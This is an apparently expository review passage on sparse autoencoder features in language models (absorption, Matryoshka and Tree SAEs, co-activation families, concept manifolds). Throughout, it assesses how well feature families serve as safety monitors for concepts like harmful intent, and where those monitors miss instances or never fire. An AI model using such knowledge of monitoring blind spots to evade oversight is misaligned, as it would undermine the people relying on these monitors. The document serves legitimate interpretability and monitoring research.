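Larger dictionaries capture things that smaller ones leave out, but they also combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart, which is called composition. The largest dictionary available therefore isn't necessarily the best choice. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine could have one feature for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one at a time. That lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any information, and it leaves no feature for blue in general.

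In such a dictionary, the "blue square" feature belongs to both the family for blue and the family for square. Connected groups work badly here. Suppose all six basic directions are at right angles and each combination is an equal mix of two. Then "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it links to both. The other eight combinations link to their own two basic features in the same way, which joins all fifteen features into one group. A monitor for blue that used the whole group would flag a red circle. Leask and colleagues found real features in the larger dictionaries that link to several features in the smaller ones.

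To see what such features consist of, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It breaks each feature into more basic parts. The meta-SAE for the 49,152-feature GPT-2 dictionary has 2,304 parts and uses about four of them per feature. It splits a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The rugby feature includes a part for words that start with R. Features for single words in GPT-2 thus seem to carry first-letter directions, as Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma.

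These parts account for only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, but they are still informative. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resemble features from a smaller dictionary trained directly on the model. Replacing them with their nearest matches from such a dictionary made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

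A feature can share a part with a concept and still not be useful in that concept's family. For example, the feature for the Android operating system has a part for Californian cities. The Einstein feature causes few false alarms in a family for scientists, because a text about Einstein is about a scientist, but in a family for Germany it would cause false alarms on physics lessons that mention him. People building a safety monitor could face a similar decision about whether to include a feature for villains' schemes in fiction. It might catch a real plan that someone has presented as a story, but it would also fire on ordinary thrillers.

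No single dictionary size is best for detection, and composition and splitting may be why. For each of eight labelled tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, Leask and colleagues trained a probe on the single best feature from each GPT-2 dictionary. Accuracy did not rise steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between tasks. They recommend trying several sizes for each purpose.

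### Matryoshka SAEs

Training a separate SAE at every size takes a lot of compute. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compare two ways to get several sizes from one SAE, pruning an ordinary dictionary and training nested dictionaries together. Nested training also changes which features the SAE learns, so it is relevant to absorption.

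Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require the first few to rebuild the activation without the rest. Their main SAE, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, has nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all five:

$$\sum_{m} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\|^2$$

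The toy model from *A is for Absorption* shows why this helps. When $u_0$ and $u_1$ are both present, learned feature 0 has an activation of only $1-\delta$, because learned feature 1 carries the remaining share $\delta$ of $u_0$. If learned feature 0 is in a nested dictionary that excludes learned feature 1, it has to rebuild the input alone, and its squared error is

$$\|u_0 + u_1 - (1-\delta)\,u_0\|^2 = 1 + \delta^2$$

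Absorbing a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction now adds $\delta^2$ to the loss on these inputs. If a sparsity penalty with weight $\lambda$ applies once, to the full dictionary, absorption also lowers the penalty by $\lambda\delta$. The net change, $\delta^2 - \lambda\delta$, is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best solution absorbs 5% of the general direction, whereas ordinary training would favour absorbing all of it. The Gemma SAEs limit the number of active features instead of using a penalty, so the exact figure doesn't apply to them, but absorption still adds $\delta^2$ to their loss.

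On the first-letter test, with an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE that used the same sparsity rule. The ordinary SAE split each letter across three features on average, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance of the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

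A small model trained on children's stories gives a clearer example. In a 300-feature dictionary, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a Lily feature and a general feature that still fired on "Lily".

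However, the training rule penalises absorption only when some nested dictionary contains the general feature but not the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048 features, every nested dictionary contains both, and the rule adds no penalty for absorption. Making the groups smaller should reduce this problem. A version with ten groups did have slightly less absorption, but it scored clearly worse on language-model performance and interpretability.

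Composition also decreased, but less sharply. Meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance of the decoder directions in the largest Matryoshka dictionary tested and 55% in an ordinary dictionary of the same size, which suggests that Matryoshka features share fewer parts.

Less absorption also doesn't guarantee better coverage of known concepts. Bussmann and colleagues tested their SAEs on models trained only on board games, where the correct features are known. Matryoshka SAEs matched the board's features about as well as other designs when few features were active, and slightly worse when many were. The researchers give this result less weight because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions. The test is still one of the few with a complete list of what the features should cover.

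Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a later variant that tries to make the most useful general features reusable. They trained a Matryoshka SAE and estimated how strongly each feature in its smallest dictionary affected the model's next-token prediction. They kept the smallest set of features that accounted for 90% of the total effect, froze their encoder directions, and retrained everything else from scratch. After seven rounds, the final core was the 197 features selected in both of the last two. SAEs trained around this core did better on absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but their features were much harder to interpret at the sparsest settings. The selection rule is also a poor fit for safety monitoring, because it favours features that often matter for predicting ordinary text, and a feature for a rare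 kind of harm is unlikely to be among the 197.

### Tree SAEs

Matryoshka training encourages a general feature to remain active alongside specific ones but doesn't require it. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the requirement into the SAE. They arrange features in levels and assign each one below the top a parent. If $p$ is the parent of feature $i$, the activation of $i$ is

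$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Like a Matryoshka SAE's loss, a Tree SAE's loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, which trains the parents to reconstruct as much as they can without their children. During training, the method moves features that have stopped firing to parents that are very active or have large errors. On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 features, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had clearly less than an ordinary Top-K SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other two.

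A child in this design can fire only when its parent does, which rules out the simplest form of absorption. The formula doesn't prevent a feature elsewhere in the tree from carrying part of the parent's direction, though. If a monitor counts any activation above zero as firing, adding a parent's descendants to a family that already includes the parent can't raise its coverage, because they are all zero wherever the parent is. The children can help show which kind of instance triggered the monitor, but features from other branches have to cover the instances the parent misses.

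Parents and children in the tree do not always have related meanings either. In one Tree SAE, a parent for time words such as "today" and "morning" had a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The pair passed the activation rule because the parent was weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues found another feature that fired on 20% of all tokens without any clear meaning, so many features fired only where it did. They therefore propose a second test for true parents and children, in which they train a linear probe to detect where the child fires and check that the decoder directions of both features align with the probe. Pairs from Tree SAEs passed far more often than pairs from other designs, but some still failed. Tree SAEs also had more features that never fire than the other designs.

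Comparing decoder directions alone would miss these families. In a Tree SAE, the average absolute cosine between parent and child decoder directions was 0.04 among pairs in which the child fired only where the parent did. This makes sense if the parent supplies the general direction and the child adds only what is specific to it. A small dictionary's weekday feature can resemble a large dictionary's Monday feature because each has to describe Mondays mostly by itself. When both features are in the same dictionary and fire together, their directions no longer need to overlap, and the 0.7 threshold would classify them as unrelated.

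### Pooling features from several sizes

A developer who already has ordinary SAEs of several sizes could skip the new designs and pool the features of those SAEs. Bussmann and Leask built a pooled SAE this way, which they call Frankenstein's SAE. They started with the 768-feature GPT-2 dictionary, went through the larger ones in order of size, and added every feature whose cosine similarity with every feature already in the pool was below 0.7. Then they retrained the decoder. The pooled SAE, with 40,214 features, had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304.

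Part of that gain comes from using more features at once. A pooled dictionary of 10,485 features had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 in an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. An ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have more active features and a lower error, so the comparison doesn't show that pooling is better.

Pooling could extend a monitor's coverage in two ways. The larger dictionaries add features for things the smaller ones never represented, such as "make sure". The smaller ones add broad features, such as the female-words feature that still fired on "Lily", without some of the gaps that appear in larger dictionaries. This second benefit depends on keeping both versions of a feature. Stitching replaces one with the other to avoid counting the same information twice in the reconstruction, but a monitor that alerts when any pooled feature fires doesn't reconstruct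 anything, so it can keep both. It doesn't need the retrained decoder either, because the pooled features keep their original encoder directions and fire on the same examples as before.

Duplicates do matter if the monitor adds up its members' activations. A common part of the concept may have a nearly identical feature in all eight dictionaries and be counted eight times, while a rare part that appears only in the largest dictionary is counted once. The sum would then be least sensitive to the instances that pooling was supposed to recover. Removing every feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7 would fix this, but it may also discard useful features, like the 281 in the GPT-2 comparison that still lowered the error. Trained weights could correct the imbalance, but training them requires labelled examples of the rare part.

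Near-duplicates add few false alarms, but broad features from small dictionaries may add many, since they can cover neighbouring concepts that a larger dictionary would separate. The added computation is more manageable because, with a fixed threshold for each feature, the monitor only has to run the encoders of the features in its family. However, someone still has to train all the dictionaries and search each one for features that belong in the family.

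Bussmann and Leask did not test their pooled dictionary on any detection task, and no published safety monitor seems to use features pooled across dictionary sizes. Given the lower reconstruction error, a pooled family could plausibly cover more instances of a concept such as harmful intent, but it is unknown whether it would do so at the same false-alarm rate as the best family from a single dictionary.

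## Grouping features by direction and by co-activation

A developer with only one dictionary can still search it for a family of features, usually by starting with one that seems to represent the concept and looking for related ones. The developer can compare decoder directions, which requires only the SAE's weights, or record which features fire on the same inputs, which requires a large sample of text. The two methods often pick different features. Features that fire on the same inputs add little to one another's coverage, so the choice of method matters for a monitor.

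### Clusters of similar directions

The usual measure of similarity between two decoder directions is their cosine, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. Joshua Engels and colleagues used it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) to group the features of an SAE for GPT-2. Their method, spectral clustering, treats the features as a network with stronger links between more similar features, and cuts the network where the links are weak. One resulting group contained features for days of the week, which together traced out a circle with the days in order. Engels and colleagues concluded that the model represents the day of the week as a position in a space of at least two dimensions, which no single direction can capture.

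Another method, HDBSCAN, groups points that have enough close neighbours and labels the rest as noise. In an informal trial, researchers ran it on the decoder directions of published SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine similarity to measure closeness. It clustered about 35% of the features in GPT-2's best layer, but labelled more than 90% as noise at every layer of Gemma.

Some clusters made obvious sense. One had 17 features for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern", and another had features for the days of the week and a feature for "yesterday". A third had five features for different senses of the word "side", which would make it a poor family for most monitors because the features have different meanings.

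The researchers judged the clusters by reading descriptions that a language model wrote from each feature's strongest examples. They selected clusters they found interesting and reported no comparison with random groups, so the trial shows only that some groups of features with similar directions are meaningful, not that a cluster contains every feature for its concept. When most features belong to no cluster, a developer can't treat a feature's absence from a concept's cluster as evidence that the feature is unrelated to that concept.

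### Why one concept can take up many directions

The weekday circle helps explain why features with similar directions exist. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) studies what happens when a concept occupies several dimensions but each SAE feature has only one direction.

Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can use only one feature to reconstruct each point. If the angle between the point and the feature's direction is $\theta$, the smallest possible error is $\sin\theta$. To keep the error below 0.1, every point must be within about 5.7 degrees of some feature's direction. Each feature covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so the full circle needs 32 features. Neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. A sphere in three dimensions needs at least about 400 features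 for the same accuracy. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of features needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The SAE could represent the circle with far fewer features if several were active at once. Four features, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. But a point halfway between two of these features needs an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a single feature pointing straight at it needs only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many narrow features that activate one at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the usual training objective pushes an SAE towards this arrangement and away from the compact one. In their simulations, five standard SAE designs, each with 256 features, spread a circle, a sphere and a helix over tens to hundreds of similar features.

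This kind of family is useful for a monitor because each member covers part of the concept that the others miss. But searching for one member's nearest neighbours may not find the whole family. If seven weekday features were evenly spaced on a circle and shared no other component, Monday's direction would have a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. A search for features whose cosine with Monday's is at least 0.7 would find none of the other days. Real weekday features probably share a general weekday component, which raises all these cosines, but the members furthest apart are still the easiest to miss. Clustering methods can group them with the rest by linking them through the features in between.

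### A matching direction doesn't show that a feature fires

The encoder alone determines whether a feature fires, so two features could have the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs. For example, if both encoders give an input a score of 1.5 before the offset, a feature with an offset of −1 fires, while one with an offset of −2 does not.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a toy model with known features. The model compressed 32 true features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained Top-K SAEs with 128 features on the compressed representations and matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction. He presented each true feature on its own in 500 inputs and checked whether its match fired. He calls a match "causally inert" if it never fires, because removing an inactive feature can't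 change the output.

According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine of 0.90 in a degraded SAE were inert, compared with 9% in a well-trained one. The 77% figure overstates the result because it is 17 of all 22 closest matches, whatever their cosine, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having a cosine above 0.90. In a more tightly controlled re-run, 18 of the 22 passed in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 (17%) were inert. In the well-trained SAE, all 22 passed and 2 were inert.

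Those two matches had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 because Bal's matching ignored the sign, so an exactly opposite direction counted as a perfect match. The toy model had stored some true features in pairs with opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each pair. Because an SAE feature's activation can't be negative, that feature fired for one member of the pair and never for the other. A search that kept the sign would have rejected these matches. Bal reports five such pairs, the same as the number of inert matches in the re-run, so ignoring the sign may explain all five inert matches.

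Opposite pairs don't explain every case, however. When Bal repeated the re-run on a different operating system, tiny rounding differences produced a fourth inert match in the degraded SAE. It had a cosine of 0.924 and was not part of an opposite pair. Its score was close to the Top-K cutoff, and other features displaced it. A developer who found this feature by direction could not tell from the weights that it was useless as a detector.

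Steering wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either. To steer a model, a researcher sets a feature to a chosen value and observes how the output changes. Bal found that the inert features in opposite pairs still steered the model well when he used the correct sign. A developer who tested a family only by steering could therefore keep members that never raise an alarm.

Bal also applied the test to a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts he defined through example texts. Only seven concepts had a close enough match, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of those matches never fired. A handful of features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so taking whichever feature is nearest to a concept's direction can add a feature that has little to do with the concept.

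Similarity in direction also doesn't reliably predict which features fire together. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap between feature directions in SAEs for vision models, both across the whole dictionary and among features active on the same input. In standard SAEs, directions overlapped relatively little across the dictionary, but those of features that fired together often did overlap. Their own design, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had more overlap across the dictionary but less among features that fired together.

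### Families built from co-activation

Finding which features fire together requires running the SAE on data and counting how often they do. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "feature family" for groups they found this way. Each family has a broad "parent" feature and several narrower "children" from the same dictionary.

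Their data were about 272,000 abstracts of astronomy papers and 153,000 of computer-science papers. An OpenAI embedding model turned each abstract into a single vector, and the team trained Top-K SAEs on these vectors. "Firing together" therefore means firing on the same abstract, which is a looser condition than firing on the same token. The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep only the features whose labels let a language model predict well where they fire, with an F1 and a correlation of at least 0.8.
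2. For each pair of features, count the abstracts on which both fire. If $A_{ik}$ is 1 when feature $i$ fires on abstract $k$ and 0 otherwise, the count is $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{jk}$.
3. Divide $C_{ij}$ by the number of abstracts on which feature $i$ fires. This gives the share of feature $i$'s abstracts on which feature $j$ also fires. Discard links below 0.1.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop.
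5. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one. Start from each feature that has no link pointing to it, and collect everything below it as a family.
6. Remove the parents and build the tree again, for three passes in all, to find smaller families inside the larger ones. Drop near-duplicate families.

Suppose a parent fires on 10,000 abstracts, a child fires on 500, and both fire on 450 of the same abstracts. The parent fires on 90% of the child's abstracts, so the link is strong, even though the child fires on only 4.5% of the parent's. This measure suits a search for narrow features under a broad one, but it also favours parents that fire very often. A parent that fires on 15% of all abstracts would, by chance, fire on about 15% of an unrelated feature's abstracts and pass the 0.1 threshold.

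GPT-4o summarized each family from its members' labels, then used the summary to predict which abstracts would activate the family. O'Neill and colleagues compared how often children fired with their parent and how often they fired with one another. The table gives the typical results. In its last column, a clean family is one whose summary scored at least 0.8 on both F1 and correlation.

| Subject | Dictionary size | F1 of the family's summary | Parent–child ratio | Share of features in a clean family |
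|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 0.86 | 11.0 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 0.86 | 11.8 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 0.80 | 6.9 | 24% |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 0.73 | 2.4 | 23% |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 0.73 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Computer science | 9,216 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 41% |

The typical family had five to seven members. In astronomy, the parent–child pattern is clear because children fired with their parent far more often than with one another. In the largest computer-science dictionary, the difference was slight, so the hierarchy there is weak. The larger SAEs also had more features active at once, so it is impossible to say how much of the change comes from dictionary size.

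The F1 scores provide little information about coverage. GPT-4o's test used abstracts that strongly activated the family's members, so it couldn't detect abstracts on the same subject that activated none of them. O'Neill and colleagues suggest comparing their features and families with the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, a standard list of the field's topics. That comparison would come closer to testing coverage, because the thesaurus doesn't depend on what the SAE has learned.

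In another experiment, which is indirectly relevant to coverage, they changed search queries by turning features up or down, then had a language model identify from the new results which topic had changed. As a baseline, they had a language model rewrite the query. Adjusting whole families beat the baseline only when they turned a topic down. They suggest that removing a topic may require suppressing all the related features, whereas adding one doesn't require activating every child feature. Monitoring is more like removing a topic, because any feature missing from the family can leave a gap in coverage.

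### Hubs, spokes and missing members

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for co-activation token by token in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They measured it with the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If $N_i$ is the set of tokens on which feature $i$ fires, then

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i \cup N_j|}$$

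This measure scores a broad parent and a narrow child quite differently than O'Neill's does. Two features score highly only if they fire on mostly the same tokens. The pair with 10,000 and 500 firings and 450 in common has a Jaccard similarity of $450/10{,}050$, or about 0.045, because most of the parent's firings don't involve the child. Clarke and colleagues then removed weak links until every connected group had at most 200 features, and treated each remaining group as a cluster.

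Researchers found a cluster of eight features for days of the week in GPT-2's first layer. Seven were "spokes" that each fired on one day. The eighth was a "hub" that fired alongside the spokes when the day's name had no space before it. The hub looked like a second feature for Tuesday when judged by its strongest examples alone, and its role became clear only when the researchers examined the whole cluster. The spokes fire at different times, as one would want in a family with good coverage, so the method could group them only because the hub fired with each of them.

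In one Gemma cluster, by contrast, the hub fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts, such as "one of", "some of" and "all of", and the spokes indicate which amount. The "some of" and "all of" spokes both fire for "many of", with "some of" the stronger. Both also fire for "almost all of", but there "all of" is stronger. Since the hub fires on all of these phrases, the spokes add no coverage to a monitor for them, but they could help a reviewer understand an alarm.

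Ambiguous text can also activate several members at once. In a GPT-2 cluster for the word "how", clear questions and clear statements mostly activated different features, while phrases that could be either, such as "how I train you", split the activation among several. If a request of uncertain intent also split the activation, a monitor that sums the members' activations might flag it when the any-member rule would not.

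The clusters also had gaps. GPT-2's cluster for the months of the year didn't include May. The dictionary had a feature for May, but it wasn't in any cluster. In Gemma, a cluster for number words covered "two" to "ten" but not "one". To find out why, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect number words from one to ten. The feature for "one" was closer in direction to the probe than any other feature in the dictionary, but it rarely fired with the other number features. A search by direction would have immediately found this feature, which a search by co-activation couldn't find. Clarke and colleagues suspect that the gap is connected to feature absorption but didn't test this.

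They looked through clusters by hand for interpretable examples, so it is unclear how many other clusters have similar gaps. They also found that as dictionaries grew, clusters became smaller and included a smaller share of features. The method may therefore help less with the large dictionaries a developer would want for rare kinds of harm.

### Two meanings of "family"

Zhang, Lin and colleagues define these patterns in terms of sets. Let $N$ be the set of inputs on which a broad feature fires in a small dictionary, and let $N_1, \dots, N_r$ be the sets for the features that replace it in a larger one. Feature splitting means that

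$$N \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} N_j \quad \text{and} \quad N_j \cap N_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \ne l$$

The narrow features together cover what the broad one covered, and they hardly overlap. For a family, Zhang, Lin and colleagues require co-activation instead, so that at least some inputs activate every member:

$$\bigcap_{j=1}^{r} N_j \ne \varnothing$$

By this definition, a set of split features is usually not a family. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 isn't one either, because no token is both a Monday and a Tuesday. Even one of O'Neill's families would fail the test if two of its children never fired together. So a developer who reads that an SAE has a "family" for a concept can't tell from the word whether its members fire on different tokens or redundantly on the same ones.

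To see how this affects coverage, suppose a labelled set has 100 instances of a concept. Feature A fires on 50 of them, and features B and C fire on 20 each. For simplicity, assume that none of these features fires on anything else.

| Pattern | A and B together | A and C together | B and C together | Instances covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three take turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B and C partly overlap with A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
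| B and C fire only when A does | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50 |

O'Neill's measure, the share of B's firings on which A also fires, is 0 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. The Jaccard similarity of A and B is 0, 0.17 and 0.40 in the same rows. Both measures are highest when B and C add no coverage, and grouping by either one would leave out B and C when they add the most. O'Neill's threshold of 0.1 still admits them in the second row, where half of B's firings and half of C's are new. So a family found this way may improve coverage, but the strength of its links doesn't show by how much.

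These counts don't determine the features' directions, so a search by direction could give any result for any row, but the way SAEs learn makes some results more likely. In the first row, the three features may be neighbouring slices of a concept like the weekday circle, with directions similar enough for clustering to find them. In the third row, the parent and child directions may be nearly at right angles, as they were in Tree SAEs. A search by direction would then miss the children, but the monitor would lose no coverage.

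Neither method reliably finds features that have absorbed part of a concept. The "short" feature and the main feature for S activate on different instances, as in the first row of the table, so co-activation does not link them, and the "short" feature's direction is too far from the probe for S to pass a useful threshold. It would work better to count how many of the instances missed by the monitor each remaining feature catches. In the first row, a monitor with only feature A misses 50 instances, of which B and C would each catch 20. In the third row, B and C would catch none of the instances that A misses.

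Co-activation can also suggest a hierarchy that isn't there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of artificial points whose labels had no parents or children. They measured how much of a neighbouring cluster fell inside the region where all the features for one cluster fired together. Regions for clusters near the centre contained 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while regions for outer clusters contained 70–73% of their central neighbours. A parent–child pattern in co-activation counts may therefore reflect where the concepts lie in the activation space. Before adding child features to a monitor, a developer needs to read the texts they fire on, including those where the parent doesn't fire.

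## Continuous concepts in Llama 3.1: families whose members rarely fire together

Grouping features by co-activation works only if members of a family sometimes fire together. Clarke and colleagues could group GPT-2's weekday features only because a hub feature fired alongside each one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't need such a hub. The method also counts two features as related if they fire together less often than chance would predict.

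### Concepts with a range of values

Temperature, age and colour all vary by degree. To see how a model represents them, Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, sets of prompts that differed mainly in one such value. For temperature, they used 150 versions of "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside". They recorded the layer 19 activation on each prompt's last token and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

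The activations formed smooth shapes. Weekdays lay on a circle, years on a coil, and about 900 colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with similar values close together. Such a smooth curve or surface is called a manifold. The researchers use the word loosely and say that whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition remains an open question.

A model could contain such a shape without using it. To check, the researchers shifted the activation for one prompt in small steps along the shape and tracked the model's next-word probabilities. As they moved along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the position on the curve.

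### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can represent a manifold with a few features that work together or with many that each handle a small part. Let $k_M$ be the dimension of the flat space that a manifold $M$ occupies. A circle has $k_M = 2$, because it needs a plane, even though a single angle gives the position on it. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures $M$ with precision $\varepsilon$ if it has a fixed set $S$ of at most $k_M$ features for which

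$$\Big\| x_m - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_m)\,d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x_m \text{ on } M$$

To capture a continuous concept, an SAE must reconstruct all of the concept's values from the same few features. If an SAE captured the weekday circle, two features would represent all seven days, and how strongly each one fired would distinguish the days.

This limit is slightly too strict for ordinary SAEs. Because activations can't be negative, two features can represent only points in the wedge between their directions. A circle around the point where every feature is inactive therefore needs at least three features.

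The alternative to capture is tiling, in which each feature covers a patch of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the patches hardly overlap, as with one feature per weekday. In dilution, several features fire at each point, and the set of active features changes gradually along the manifold. For example, one feature might cover Monday to Wednesday and another Tuesday to Thursday.

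They also prove that capture follows if the SAE reconstructs the manifold well, some $k_M$ of its decoder directions span the right space, and any two directions in the dictionary have an absolute cosine below $1/(2k_M - 1)$. For a circle, this limit is 1/3. Real dictionaries often exceed it, since neighbouring features on a tiled circle can have cosines close to 1. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing which features to activate, whereas a trained encoder selects them in one step.

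### A benchmark with 48 known shapes

To test these ideas where the right answer is known, the researchers built artificial data from eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, coils and Möbius strips. They made six versions of each, giving 48 shapes, and placed each in a randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained Top-K SAEs with 512 features and $K$ from 3 to 25 on two million inputs.

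To score capture, they first picked the feature whose decoder direction explained the most variance in a shape's contribution. They removed the part it explained, picked the best feature for the remainder, and repeated this until they had about $k_M$ features. They then silenced all other features and measured how much of the shape's variance the chosen ones could rebuild.

The score was highest near $K = 4$. At lower values, unrelated shapes shared features, and at higher values, many redundant features fired at each point. An SAE with $K = 4$ has only four active features, but four shapes need about ten, because each occupies about 2.6 dimensions on average. The peak therefore doesn't show that a complete group of features fired on every input.

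### How many features a concept takes up in Llama

For the real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text: standard SAEs with a sparsity penalty, JumpReLU, Top-K, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 features. The main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance of the activations. Of the 25 SAEs listed, 16 met this threshold.

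They repeated the capture test on the manifolds from the prompts. As they added features, the variance explained levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these concepts. But the result is an average over all the manifolds and SAE types, so it doesn't show whether one type, such as Matryoshka, came closer to capture.

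According to their description, a diluted group is often about ten times as large as $k_M$. For the weekday circle, that would mean around 20 features instead of two, so a developer who stops at five may have only a small part of the group.

A monitor that raises an alarm when any feature in the group fires may not need the whole group, though. Suppose 20 day-of-the-week features each cover three neighbouring days. Three well-chosen features could cover the whole week, but ten that cover only days from Monday to Thursday would miss the weekend.

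The features for years show how irregular the tiles can be. In most of the SAEs, some features responded to a year's last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. A monitor for dates in the 1990s could use a decade feature, but adding the last-digit feature for 1997 would cause false alarms because it also fires on 1987 and 2007.

A larger dictionary may also use its extra features on concepts that it already covers. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model SAE training as allocating each new feature to wherever it reduces the total loss most. The new feature can divide a common manifold more finely or represent a rare concept for the first time. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that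 the loss on a manifold with $n$ features falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding features to the manifold keeps reducing the loss for so long that most features end up there. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

That would be bad for safety monitoring, because many harmful concepts are rare. But Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on toy shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. If real manifolds are like that, larger dictionaries would still have room for rare concepts.

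### The Ising model

To find the members of a tiled concept without labels, Bhalla and colleagues borrow a model from physics. The Ising model originally described magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences the others. Here each feature is either on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$), and the probability of a whole pattern of features is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

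The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how features $i$ and $j$ depend on each other, given all the other features. If the coupling is positive, each feature is more likely to fire when the other does, and if it is negative, each is less likely to. If it is zero, neither feature gives any further information about the other.

Accounting for the other features matters because two features can fire together for an indirect reason. Features for "defendant" and "appeal" may fire together only because both fire on legal documents. If a third feature identifies legal documents, it can account for this pattern in the model, leaving the direct coupling between "defendant" and "appeal" near zero.

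The three ways of representing a manifold should leave different patterns of couplings:

| Representation | Size of the group | Couplings between members |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k_M$ | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Much larger than $k_M$ | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Much larger than $k_M$ | Mixed |

Seven weekday features that each fire on a different day would together cover every day, but every co-activation count between them would be zero. Two unrelated features with the same firing rate, say 0.1% of tokens, would fire together by chance on about 100 tokens in a sample of 100 million.

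An ordinary correlation barely registers the difference. It is zero for the unrelated pair and about −0.001 for Monday and Tuesday. For two features considered alone, the coupling is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4} \ln \frac{p_{\text{both}}\;p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{only first}}\;p_{\text{only second}}}$$

This is zero for the unrelated pair. If Monday and Tuesday fired together on just one token, it would be about −1.15. If they never did, it would fall without limit, but the study's fitting procedure prevents this by penalising complicated models.

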